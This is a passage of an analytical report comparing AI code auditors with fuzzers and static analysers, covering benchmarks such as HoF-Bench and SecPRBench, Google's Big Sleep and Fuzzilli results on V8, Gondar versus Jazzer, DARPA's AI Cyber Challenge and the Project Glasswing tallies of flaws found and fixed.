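The JavaScript and PHP projects are web software, such as the medical records system OpenEMR, while the C projects are infrastructure: OpenSSL, curl, the encryption library GnuTLS and the Apache web server. Differences in the types of flaw don't fully explain the gap between languages, because it also appears among flaws in login and permission checks, which occur in all three. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each such flaw in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C.

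Simecek and colleagues can only guess at the reason. In web code, the supplied files usually show where untrusted data enters, whereas a C flaw may depend on something that happened many calls earlier. File length also mattered, with fewer models finding the flaw in longer files.

Other tests also found low detection rates for small or older models working on isolated C code. ZeroPath, which sells AI code scanning, reports in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* that Opus 4.6 found at most a quarter of the flaws in 435 C functions taken from real CVEs. But four models found about three quarters of the flaws in SecPRBench, which consists entirely of C, C++ and Rust projects. Those models were larger, could explore the rest of the project, and started from a short list of changed lines. The 31% for C in HoF-Bench is best read as a result for cheap models that receive a few files, not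 as an upper limit for AI auditors on C.

The larger problem with HoF-Bench is that it includes only flaws found by AI auditors. It leaves out flaws that language models can't detect, so recall for any similar tool is probably higher than it would be on a neutral list. The test by Yohn and colleagues has the reverse problem, because its answer key came from a static analyser.

### Logic bugs

A program has a logic bug when it breaks a rule its developers intended, such as that customers may see only their own invoices. These rules are often unwritten. A fuzzer with sanitizers can detect an invalid memory read in any program, but no general check can detect a broken business rule, and a static analyser needs a rule that describes the mistake. AI auditors should therefore have the most to add on logic bugs.

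Among the large groups of flaws, the models in SecPRBench did worst on logic errors. Average recall was 51.5% on the 86 logic errors and 73.1% on the 125 memory-safety flaws, and 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found were logic errors. Part of the gap comes from V8, which was the hardest project overall and contains about a third of the logic errors. But every model also did worse on logic errors outside V8, by 4 to 22 percentage points.

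Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, both on historical cases and in a search for unknown ones, and found that the simplest methods worked best. An oracle is a check that signals when a program has gone wrong, as a sanitizer does for memory errors.

That fits Li and colleagues' finding that general coding agents beat more elaborate AI tools, and the small gain from extra briefings in HoF-Bench. The Defending Code harness is a counterexample, since its more elaborate process found more flaws than Opus 5.5 did with a plain prompt. Anthropic sells the models, and a ranking of four ways to use them helps people build AI auditors but doesn't show how many of the same bugs an analyser with project-specific rules would have caught.

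### Agreement between models and between runs

Several companies have measured how often AI auditors report the same thing. Their figures are strikingly low, and easy to misread.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a study by Echo, a software supply chain company. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same harness. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and code that an attacker can't reach, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one. Mythos produced the most validated findings but cost $303, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 and GLM-5.3 cost $22. GLM-5.3 also found issues that the other two missed.

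The most widely repeated figure comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, which compared three AI scanners on one Java application of 50,000 lines. The company sells tools that monitor applications while they run, and its article ends by recommending that approach. The scanners were a simple prompt and a set of specialised agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a beta version of Anthropic's Claude Security. Of the 59 distinct findings, 3 (5%) appeared in all three scanners' results and 42 appeared in only one. Markovic (2026) later repeated the 5% figure in a headline about AI security tools in general, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*.

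That 5% deserves some caution. The three scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, so all three could have agreed on at most 8 of 36, or 22%, even if the longest list had contained both shorter ones. The counts are also inconsistent, because three findings shared by all three scanners, 14 shared by two and 42 reported once make 79 reports, but the scanners returned 63. Either some reports counted towards several findings, or the figures come from different runs.

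In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, only two of 53 vulnerability categories across two codebases were caught by all four models. But one model, Gemma4, ran on only one of the codebases, and some of the categories may be false alarms.

Low agreement between two tools can mean that they find different flaws or that they raise different false alarms. If each tool finds 10 of a program's 100 flaws at random and raises no false alarms, they will share about one of 19 distinct findings, or 5%, and running both will nearly double the number of flaws found. If both find the same 10 flaws and each raises 95 false alarms of its own, they will share 10 of 200 distinct findings, also 5%, but the second tool will add only 95 false alarms to triage. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the findings.

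Echo's result looks more like the first case, because Echo had already removed what it judged to be false alarms, though its checking was incomplete. It sent the 55 issues rated high or critical to automated testing with attack inputs, which confirmed 31 of them at high severity. Mitchell calls all 121 "potential issues". Much of Contrast Security's result fits the second case. Its staff checked every finding rated high or critical and found that a meaningful portion were false alarms, some of them in code that never runs. But only two of the three scanners reported the two clearest real flaws, both failures to check permissions, so a team that kept only unanimous findings would have discarded them.

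In 2025, most of the flaws that AI auditors reported were false alarms. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, Semgrep's researchers reviewed more than 400 findings on 11 large Python web applications. Only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. Those tests used much older models, and Li and colleagues measured far fewer false alarms for a newer version of Codex.

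Agreement between models doesn't prove that a finding is real, either. Contrast Security had three models from different companies vote on 523 findings, with a further step to settle disagreements, but its engineers still judged half of the findings that passed to be false.

Comparisons between models also need to account for how much one model's results vary between runs. Contrast Security ran its simple scanner three times on the same code, and 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared in all three runs. With an Opus model, 7 of roughly 28 did. Tal and colleagues report that in Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0, findings on Snyk Code's own list usually recurred in all five runs, but only 22 of the 161 others did.

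| Test | What ran | Findings common to all | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Three models | 1 of 121 | 1% |
| SRLabs | Four models | 2 of 53 categories | 4% |
| Contrast Security | Three scanners | 3 of 59 | 5% |
| Contrast Security | One scanner three times, Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of about 35 | 17% |
| Contrast Security | One scanner three times, Opus | 7 of about 28 | 25% |
| Tal and colleagues | Five runs, findings on Snyk Code's list | 134 of 158 | 85% |
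| Tal and colleagues | Five runs, other findings | 22 of 161 | 14% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between models may be variation between runs of the same model. Echo's 1% would be more informative if the same study had run each model three times.

Keeping only the findings that appear in every run would discard most of the real flaws that models found in HoF-Bench, although Snyk's result suggests that real flaws recur and false alarms don't. When a model found a flaw there at least once in four passes, it found it in all four only 38% of the time, so the filter would discard the other 62%. The two benchmarks differ mostly in difficulty. Snyk's applications were small and its matching rule was loose, and flaws that easy to find turn up in every run. In real projects, models find many flaws in some runs and miss them in others.

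### Whether older tools ran on the same cases

SecPRBench scored eight models and two security harnesses, and the HoF-Bench paper scored ten models in one scanner. Neither ran a static analyser or a fuzzer, although AISLE has separately used HoF-Bench in a comparison with static analysers. The lack of such comparisons is the main gap in the evidence on real project histories. Finding 78% of the 265 flaws would be a very good result if a well-configured analyser caught 10% of them, but an unremarkable one if it caught 70%.

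A baseline score from one test can't be used in another, because the flaws and the rules for counting a flaw as found differ. Snyk Code's recall has varied almost fivefold between benchmarks, so the choice of baseline could lead to almost any conclusion.

If someone ran the older tools on these cases, the way the flaws were selected would affect the results. SecPRBench is biased against static analysers, as other lists of disclosed flaws are, because every flaw in it had passed whatever checks its project applied before accepting the change. The bias is stronger in HoF-Bench. Simecek and colleagues note that its projects had gone through years of human review, fuzzing and commercial static analysis before AISLE's tool examined them, so the list holds flaws that the older methods had missed and an AI auditor had found. A static analyser would almost certainly score low on it.

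Fuzzers did find some of SecPRBench's flaws. Its 15 cases from the font library FreeType come partly from commits linked to OSS-Fuzz. For those flaws, it would be useful to compare how long the fuzzer took to catch the flaw after the change was merged with the few minutes an AI auditor needs to review the change before it is merged.

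## AI auditors compared with fuzzers

SecPRBench and HoF-Bench compared AI auditors only with one another, but Google has run a fuzzer and an AI auditor on the same software. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) counts the flaws each reported in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. The AI auditor, Big Sleep, reported 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, reported 37. Most other comparisons use lists of known flaws. In several of them the AI system contains a fuzzer, so they measure what a language model adds to fuzzing, not whether it can replace a fuzzer.

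### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8

V8 runs the JavaScript in web pages, so an attacker can feed it input by getting someone to open a page. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, generates JavaScript programs because random bytes would rarely form one that an engine accepts.

Both tools look for flaws in newly added code. Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously and usually start testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with instructions to review the latest changes and write a test program for any bug it finds. Both send their reports through ClusterFuzz, Google's system for sorting crashes, which files them in Chrome's issue tracker, where Groß could count them. The count starts in April because Google switched on Big Sleep's automatic pipeline that month.

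Which tool comes out ahead depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Labelled vulnerabilities, without duplicates and reports that led to no fix | 45 | 37 |

The first count includes many configuration and integration problems that Big Sleep reported early on, such as a fault in V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Groß considers these reports legitimate but of little consequence for security. Only 22% of Big Sleep's reports carry the tracker's vulnerability label, compared with 56% of Fuzzilli's, which is why Fuzzilli leads the second count by almost two to one.

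The second count includes many duplicates, because ClusterFuzz recognises a repeated crash by its stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program failed), and one flaw can crash a program in slightly different places. On 11 May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report, assigned it to an engineer, and closed it the same day because the test no longer failed. Groß thinks developers had probably just fixed the same flaw under another report.

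For the third count, Groß dropped reports marked as duplicates or intended behaviour, and kept the rest only if at least one fix referred to them. This left 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports and 45 of Big Sleep's 95. It is the best of the three counts because it comes closest to counting each flaw once, and because a developer's fix is some evidence that the flaw was real. The rule could still drop a valid report if the developer cited only the other tool's report in the fix. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep.

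### How many flaws both tools can find

Groß estimated the overlap between the tools in two ways and got very different answers.

The first estimate of the overlap, 25%, comes from the bug tracker, where Groß looked for flaws that both tools had reported during the six months. Groß acknowledges that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that if Fuzzilli reports a flaw within hours and a developer fixes it the same day, Big Sleep may never analyse the faulty code. A flaw that both tools could have found is then recorded as found only by Fuzzilli.

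The second estimate, roughly 60%, comes from experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. These tested how many of the flaws both approaches could find, regardless of which one had reported them. This avoids the timing problem, but it could err the other way. If the model behind Big Sleep was trained on public reports of those flaws, it would find them more easily than new ones.

Suppose that overlap means the share of all distinct flaws that both tools found. Applied to the 45 and 37 vulnerabilities, the two estimates give approximately these numbers:

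| Overlap | Found by both | Big Sleep only | Fuzzilli only | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 29 | 21 | 66 |
| 60% | 31 | 14 | 6 | 51 |

If Fuzzilli and Big Sleep overlap on 25% of the flaws, switching off Fuzzilli would lose 32% of all the flaws and switching off Big Sleep would lose 44%. If they overlap on 60%, the losses would be 12% and 27%. Either way, a team that ran only one of the tools would miss real vulnerabilities, and Groß recommends that software makers use both fuzzing and AI agents.

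The table also shows that the lead of 45 to 37 is weak evidence of a real difference. McNemar's test on the flaws that only one method found gives a p-value of 0.32 for a split of 29 to 21 and 0.12 for 14 to 6. Big Sleep may be slightly better at finding V8 vulnerabilities, but six months of data isn't enough to establish that.

Some kinds of flaw are easier to find with one approach than the other. A fuzzer would probably miss a broken blocking mechanism because it doesn't make the engine crash, whereas a model can notice the mistake by reading the code. In a talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said that concurrency problems, which depend on the timing of parallel tasks, remain hard to find through fuzzing. By contrast, Fuzzilli can try huge numbers of programs without any reason to suspect a particular line, which probably helps with flaws that look harmless in the source code.

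Groß did not compare costs. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has tuned neither to find the most flaws per dollar. The cost per flaw would therefore mostly reflect how much tuning each system had received. The lack of a cost comparison is a large gap, since a company with a fixed budget needs to know how to divide it between the two.

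Google makes both tools and has an interest in showing that its AI works, while Groß, who created Fuzzilli and has led Google's V8 security team, might favour the fuzzer. Readers can partly guard against both biases by checking the raw counts, because the article links to the issue tracker searches behind them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, though, because Google hasn't published how Big Sleep works. Google may also have changed the model or the harness during the six months, in which case the 45 flaws weren't all found by the same configuration.

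V8 is an unusual target because few programs have a purpose-built fuzzer that starts on every change within hours. GStreamer, for example, has only two fuzz targets. On software like GStreamer, an AI auditor would probably beat the existing fuzzing by much more than 45 to 37. However, the count of 37 covers only Fuzzilli, and the V8 team runs other fuzzers too, so it may understate what fuzzing as a whole finds in V8. Groß leaves other programs, fuzzers and AI systems to future work. Google also uses AI on Chrome well beyond Big Sleep's daily review, as its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes.

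### Searching V8 from a list of old flaws

In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) searched V8 with a different AI system, AFuzz. Despite the paper's title, AFuzz is an AI auditor. It starts from reports of past flaws rather than from sample inputs. One agent reads a report and its fix and works out the root cause. A second looks for other places in V8 where the same mistake could occur, and a third writes and runs test programs to check each suspicion. A fourth repeats the successful tests and accepts or rejects the result.

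Park and Yun collected 3,146 past V8 security bugs and had the budget to process about 750 of them. AFuzz ran for about a month between February and April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. Developers had fixed 28 and confirmed two more when the paper appeared. Four of the bugs earned security bounties, worth $35,000 in total, and two of those received CVEs. Many of the others are departures from the JavaScript standard or errors on less common processors. Big Sleep's reports on V8 also include many real bugs but far fewer vulnerabilities.

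One of the CVEs shows an advantage of AI auditors over fuzzers. Big Sleep had earlier found that one of V8's compilers kept a count in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. Starting from that report, AFuzz found the same mistake in another of V8's compilers, where triggering it takes a program with about 66,000 branches that all lead to the same place. A fuzzer is unlikely to generate such a program by chance, and it wouldn't get there by mutating the test program for the first flaw, because the two programs are completely different. The case also shows that one AI auditor can miss a flaw that another finds, since the second flaw remained in V8 after Big Sleep reported the first.

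To confirm that ordinary fuzzing rarely finds such bugs, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours. It found nothing and covered 17.85% of the code. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because even all of Google's copies of Fuzzilli together would often find no vulnerability that led to a fix in that time. In the 183 days of Groß's data, they found 37, or about one every five days. V8's own fuzzers had also found at least one of AFuzz's 40 bugs a day before Park and Yun reported it. The V8 developer who handled the report still thanked them, because the fuzzers' results hadn't made clear what was going wrong.

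The list of old flaws matters a great deal to AFuzz's results. Park and Yun also ran it without the list, giving it only the parts of V8 to explore, and spent about $1,000 at each of three effort settings:

| Effort setting | Bugs found with the list | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 4 | 0 |

The totals were nine bugs with the list and two without it, for similar spending. If the list made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time, so the evidence for its value is suggestive but not strong. A project with few public bug reports can't use AFuzz in the same way, but Park and Yun found that old V8 flaws can help find bugs in similar software. Starting from 100 V8 flaws for each engine, AFuzz found 14 bugs in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari, and five in Firefox's SpiderMonkey, one of them a duplicate.

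Across nine configurations, each given 100 old flaws, AFuzz's final reports contained 38 real bugs and 8 false alarms, a precision of 83%. Running tests before reporting gives an AI auditor some of the reliability that fuzzers get from a reproducible crash.

The cost per bug depended on how Park and Yun divided the work. In a test on 100 old flaws at high effort, the four-agent version found nine bugs for $2,846, or $316 each, and a single agent found eight for $1,189, or $149 each. A budget of $1,000 bought three bugs from the four-agent version and eight from the single agent. Park and Yun did each of these runs only once, so some of the differences are probably luck.

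A repeat test showed how much luck can matter. Park and Yun reran AFuzz five times on each old flaw that had led it to one of 21 bugs. The most successful configuration found the bug again in 32 of 105 runs, about 30%, and found 15 of the 21 bugs at least once. Independent runs with a 30% success rate would have found 17 or 18. Fuzzing is also random, but another hour of fuzzing is cheap, while repeating AFuzz on one old flaw costs between $3 and $29.

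### Bugs that don't cause a crash

Anthropic's test on logic bugs directly compared AI-assisted fuzzing with an AI model that reads the code. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results.

The test used 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine are from SQLite, and the rest are from an image library and two compression programs. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It earned credit if any input produced different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. Anthropic ran each method three times per bug. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program was supposed to obey.

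| Method | Bugs found, rule not supplied | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model writes an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| AI-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a particular outcome. When the researchers supplied the rules, the model spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the code for this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

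The usual explanation for why fuzzers miss logic bugs, that they have no check that would reveal them, can't fully explain the result here, because telling the model the rule raised the score for fuzzing only from zero to one. The model would still have had to turn the rule into a working check, and the fuzzer would have had to reach the right state of the program, two steps that reading the code avoids.

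The test doesn't show how a fuzzer would do with checks written by an expert who knows the program. SQLite's developers and Google have fuzzed SQLite for years, so its remaining bugs are partly the ones that fuzzing misses. Some of the bugs may have been described in the models' training data. Anthropic tried to measure this risk by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Better models did find far more bugs in the code-review trials. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

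### Java flaws that a fuzzer reaches but can't trigger

The best controlled comparison with a fuzzer is *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by members of Team Atlanta, a group led from the Georgia Institute of Technology. It compares their system, Gondar, with Jazzer, a widely used Java fuzzer. Gondar includes Jazzer, so the test measures how much language models add to a fuzzer.

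Jazzer has sanitizers for Java's typical dangerous operations, such as running a system command or opening a file. It reports a flaw when an input makes one of these operations do something it shouldn't. A fuzzer can therefore miss a flaw because it never produces an input that reaches the dangerous call, or because it reaches the call only with harmless data.

Fleischer and colleagues built a benchmark of 54 flaws in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen are real CVEs, 20 come from a government competition and the researchers planted the other 15. They also supplied 53 fuzz targets that together let inputs reach every flaw. This helps Jazzer, because ordinary projects often lack the fuzz targets it needs.

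With three processor cores for 12 hours per fuzz target, Jazzer reached 26 of the dangerous calls and triggered eight of the flaws. With 50 cores for 24 hours per target, more than seven years of processor time in total, it reached three more calls but again triggered eight flaws. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that half of the fuzz targets had reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes.

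Jazzer reached the dangerous call without triggering the flaw in 21 cases, and the researchers blamed complicated conditions on the input for 18 of them. Some flaws require a valid archive with a particular internal structure, or an XML document that satisfies strict type rules. In one planted flaw, the program reaches the dangerous call only if a web request includes a secret phrase, which the program checks against a cryptographic hash. Mutating random bytes will practically never produce the phrase, but a language model can read it in the source code.

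Gondar divides the problem at the same two points. It finds every place where the program uses a sink on CodeQL's list. Simple checks and a language model then discard those that an attacker can't exploit, which cuts thousands of candidates to a few hundred while keeping over 96% of the exploitable ones. One agent reads the functions on the way to each sink and writes inputs meant to reach it, using a debugger to see how far each attempt gets. Another agent starts from inputs that reached the sink and tries to trigger the flaw. Jazzer runs throughout and mutates the agents' inputs, including the failed ones.

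With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar reached 46 of the flaws and triggered 41. The table compares costs. The figure for the smaller Jazzer run is an estimate that applies the larger run's cost per core-hour:

| Configuration | Flaws triggered (of 54) | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | about $98 | about $12 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
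| Gondar, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |
| Gondar, GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar, GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |

Fleischer and colleagues emphasise that Gondar cost less than large-scale fuzzing. But the larger Jazzer run is a poor baseline for cost, because it used 33 times as much processor time as the smaller one and found nothing extra. Compared with the smaller run, the strongest version of Gondar costs about six times as much per flaw. The case for Gondar is better with cheaper models. With GPT-5-nano, it triggered 19 more flaws than Jazzer alone for roughly $80 more, and the extra fuzzing in the test found none of those 19.

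The researchers switched off parts of Gondar to see which ones mattered. One complete version of Gondar reached 42 flaws and triggered 37. Without the agent that writes inputs to reach sinks, it reached 29. Without the agent that tries to trigger flaws, it triggered 18, still more than twice Jazzer's eight. Seven of the flaws were found only when the agents and Jazzer worked together. For a flaw in Apache ZooKeeper, the agent produced an archive that was nearly right, and Jazzer's mutations made it work.

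Unlike most studies of AI combined with static analysis, this one tested versions of Gondar with the main parts removed, as well as the fuzzer alone. It is therefore strong evidence that models and fuzzers find more together than either does separately, at least for these flaws. It is less clear whether this holds for other kinds of flaw. All 54 flaws in the benchmark depend on a dangerous call, the type Gondar was designed to find. Gondar's user must also name the class of flaw to look for, while Jazzer looks for all classes at once. The benchmark has no memory errors in C programs, where fuzzers have their best record.

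Training data could have helped the models with the 19 CVEs, and possibly with the competition flaws. Fleischer and colleagues wrote both the system and the benchmark, although planting flaws for a test set is hard to avoid when no suitable benchmark exists. The gap is probably too large for these biases to explain, since Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 flaws that Jazzer missed.

The models in this test date from 2025 and early 2026. GLM-5's result differs sharply from Park and Yun's result with AFuzz, where the newer GLM-5.1 found one bug from 27 old flaws. They judged open models not yet competitive. The strength of the model probably matters less in Gondar because Gondar gives it small, well-defined jobs and uses a fuzzer to correct near misses, whereas AFuzz depends on the model to suggest where a flaw might be.

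### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

An earlier version of Gondar competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that found and fixed flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition to date for such systems. The organisers took the software for the 2025 final from projects in OSS-Fuzz, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes Team Atlanta's system. Three unscored practice rounds preceded the scored one.

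DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, 12 in Java programs and six in C. The average cost per task was about $152. The earlier version of Gondar found seven of the planted flaws and three of the real ones.

These figures are for fuzzing and language models combined. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which one of the finalists published shortly before the results, compares the seven designs. The company based it on interviews with the teams and called it a best guess, since it had not seen the others' code:

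| Approach | Teams | How they combined the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Older tools with added AI | Trail of Bits, Shellphish, LACROSSE | Fuzzers did most of the searching, and models wrote better starting inputs or descriptions of the input format |
| AI with older tools as a check | Theori, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Models reasoned about the code, and fuzzers served as a fallback |
| A balance of both | Team Atlanta, 42-b3yond-6ug | Models wrote input generators for fuzzers, or fuzzers did the main work and other methods directed them |

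Tools within each group also differ greatly. The team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain generated about 90% of its proofs of flaws through direct AI reasoning and used fuzzing only when that failed. Theori used the static analyser Infer to produce thousands of suspected flaws, which its AI agents then sorted.

Team Atlanta won, Trail of Bits came second and Theori third, each with a different approach. The results don't show how much the proportions of fuzzing and AI matter, because the contest wasn't designed to test this. No team entered a fuzzer alone or a model alone, so there is no baseline for comparison. The teams also differed in skill, in how they spent their budgets and in how reliably their software ran. Team Atlanta stresses how much engineering reliability the long, real-time contest demanded.

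Teams earned points for fixes as well as for proofs that a flaw was real, and speed and accuracy also affected their scores. Trail of Bits thought each team's strategy for submitting fixes was probably the most important factor in the final ranking. A team that made fewer mistakes could outrank one that found more flaws.

DARPA's 86% combines the results of seven systems, just as SecPRBench's total combines those of eight models, so it is weak evidence of what any one system would find. The $152 per task can't be compared with Gondar's cost per flaw, because a task might contain several flaws or none that a team could find.

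### Google's results from 2024

Google published two early results on AI and fuzzing in late 2024. In one, a model found a flaw by reading code, while in the other, models helped fuzzers find flaws, though people often cite the two together.

The first is the memory error that Big Sleep found in SQLite. Google Project Zero gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems remaining in the code. The flaw it found was only loosely related to that change. SQLite marks one column with −1, and a function that did not handle this value could write to memory just before the start of an array.

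The team found that existing fuzzing had missed the error because, as is usual, it wasn't set up to test the flawed code. The fuzz target in OSS-Fuzz didn't include the extension that contained the flaw, and another fuzz target used an older version of the function without the flaw. The team then checked that the sample inputs included the necessary keywords and ran the fuzzer AFL on a build that contained the flaw. AFL hadn't found it after 150 processor-hours.

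AFL's failed 150-hour run was short by the standards of OSS-Fuzz. The team also acknowledged that AFL is badly suited to text formats like database commands, since the database rejects most mutated commands before doing anything with them. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Two years later, Groß compared Big Sleep with such a fuzzer and found them roughly equal, though on a different program and using a Google model and harness with two more years of development.

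Google began using language models to write fuzz targets for OSS-Fuzz in 2023, and reported that these targets had led to 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. The models drafted a fuzz target, fixed any errors that stopped it from compiling, ran it and corrected its obvious mistakes, then triaged the crashes from a longer run. The new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

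The best-known of the 26 flaws is one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google believes that the existing fuzz targets, all written by people, could not have found it. OpenSSL is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs, so fuzzers may still have flaws to find even in programs with a long history of fuzzing. Another of the 26 was in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written fuzz target already covered. The model's fuzz target tested the function in a different way and exposed the flaw.

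In all 26 cases, the model wrote the fuzz target and a fuzzer found the flaw. This is evidence that AI improves fuzzing, so an AI auditor that outperforms a fuzzer with a few old, hand-written targets might not outperform the same fuzzer after a model has added several dozen new ones.

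## What discovery counts from deployed systems show

Much of the public case for AI auditors is based on how many flaws they have found in real software. Anthropic lists 37,966 suspected flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release after a search with an Anthropic model. Such counts show that AI auditors find real flaws that years of static analysis and fuzzing had missed. Like OSS-Fuzz's bug count, they can't measure recall, and they rarely measure precision because people have checked only some of the findings. Only Google's record for V8 includes a matching count for an older tool.

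### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models so that they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running tally. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the tally for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the one for 2 November:

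| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage, so a candidate may not be a real flaw. Help Net Security describes the May candidates as coming from 281 projects, but that seems to be the number of projects that had received reports. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 by then.

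Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received by November, 1,862 had passed review by the outside firms. The other 3,225 were sent without that review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The firms had also confirmed more than 4,000 findings that Anthropic had not yet passed on. Some of these repeat known flaws, but Anthropic also says it lacked the capacity to report all of them.

The 94.2% applies to the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious. Echo, the company behind the three-model comparison on Java and JavaScript code, cautions that the 1,900 findings reviewed by May were unlikely to be a random sample. The precision of the whole list could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate were false, to 99%, if every one were real. The curl project's experience, described below, suggests a figure nearer the upper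 end of that range, at least if a minor bug counts as real.

Fixes are stronger evidence, since a maintainer has to agree that something needed changing. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports only 217 fixes. That is up from VulnCheck's September count of 202, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates over the same period. The trade press reported the figure of 202, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

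KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains the gap. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the flaws, and 217 of those are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix, so 217 is probably too low. Even with the higher number, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Anthropic points out that fixes take a long time to appear.

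Anthropic's ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. This contradicts another of VulnCheck's criticisms, which treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to about 1,650 in November, as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates do raise a different problem, because they make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, all of which Anthropic had logged as separate flaws. If the unreviewed candidates contain the same share, the headline figure of 37,966 is several thousand too high.

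Maintainers also tend to consider the flaws less serious than Claude does. Help Net Security looks at the first 27 findings that received CVEs. Claude had rated eight critical, but only one of those ratings held up after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. Claude overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated one. In Temporal Server, for example, a flaw that Claude called critical scored 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

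In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported much better agreement. Contractors hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, but maintainers also know how people install and protect their software, which is hard to infer from the source code.

### Firefox, Chrome and the GitHub pilot

LWN's *Firefox* (2026) reports Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixes 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla argues that the best human researchers reason about source code to find flaws that fuzzers miss, and that the model now does this equally well. The figure of 271 is much more reliable than a count of candidate flaws because Mozilla's developers judged each one worth fixing.

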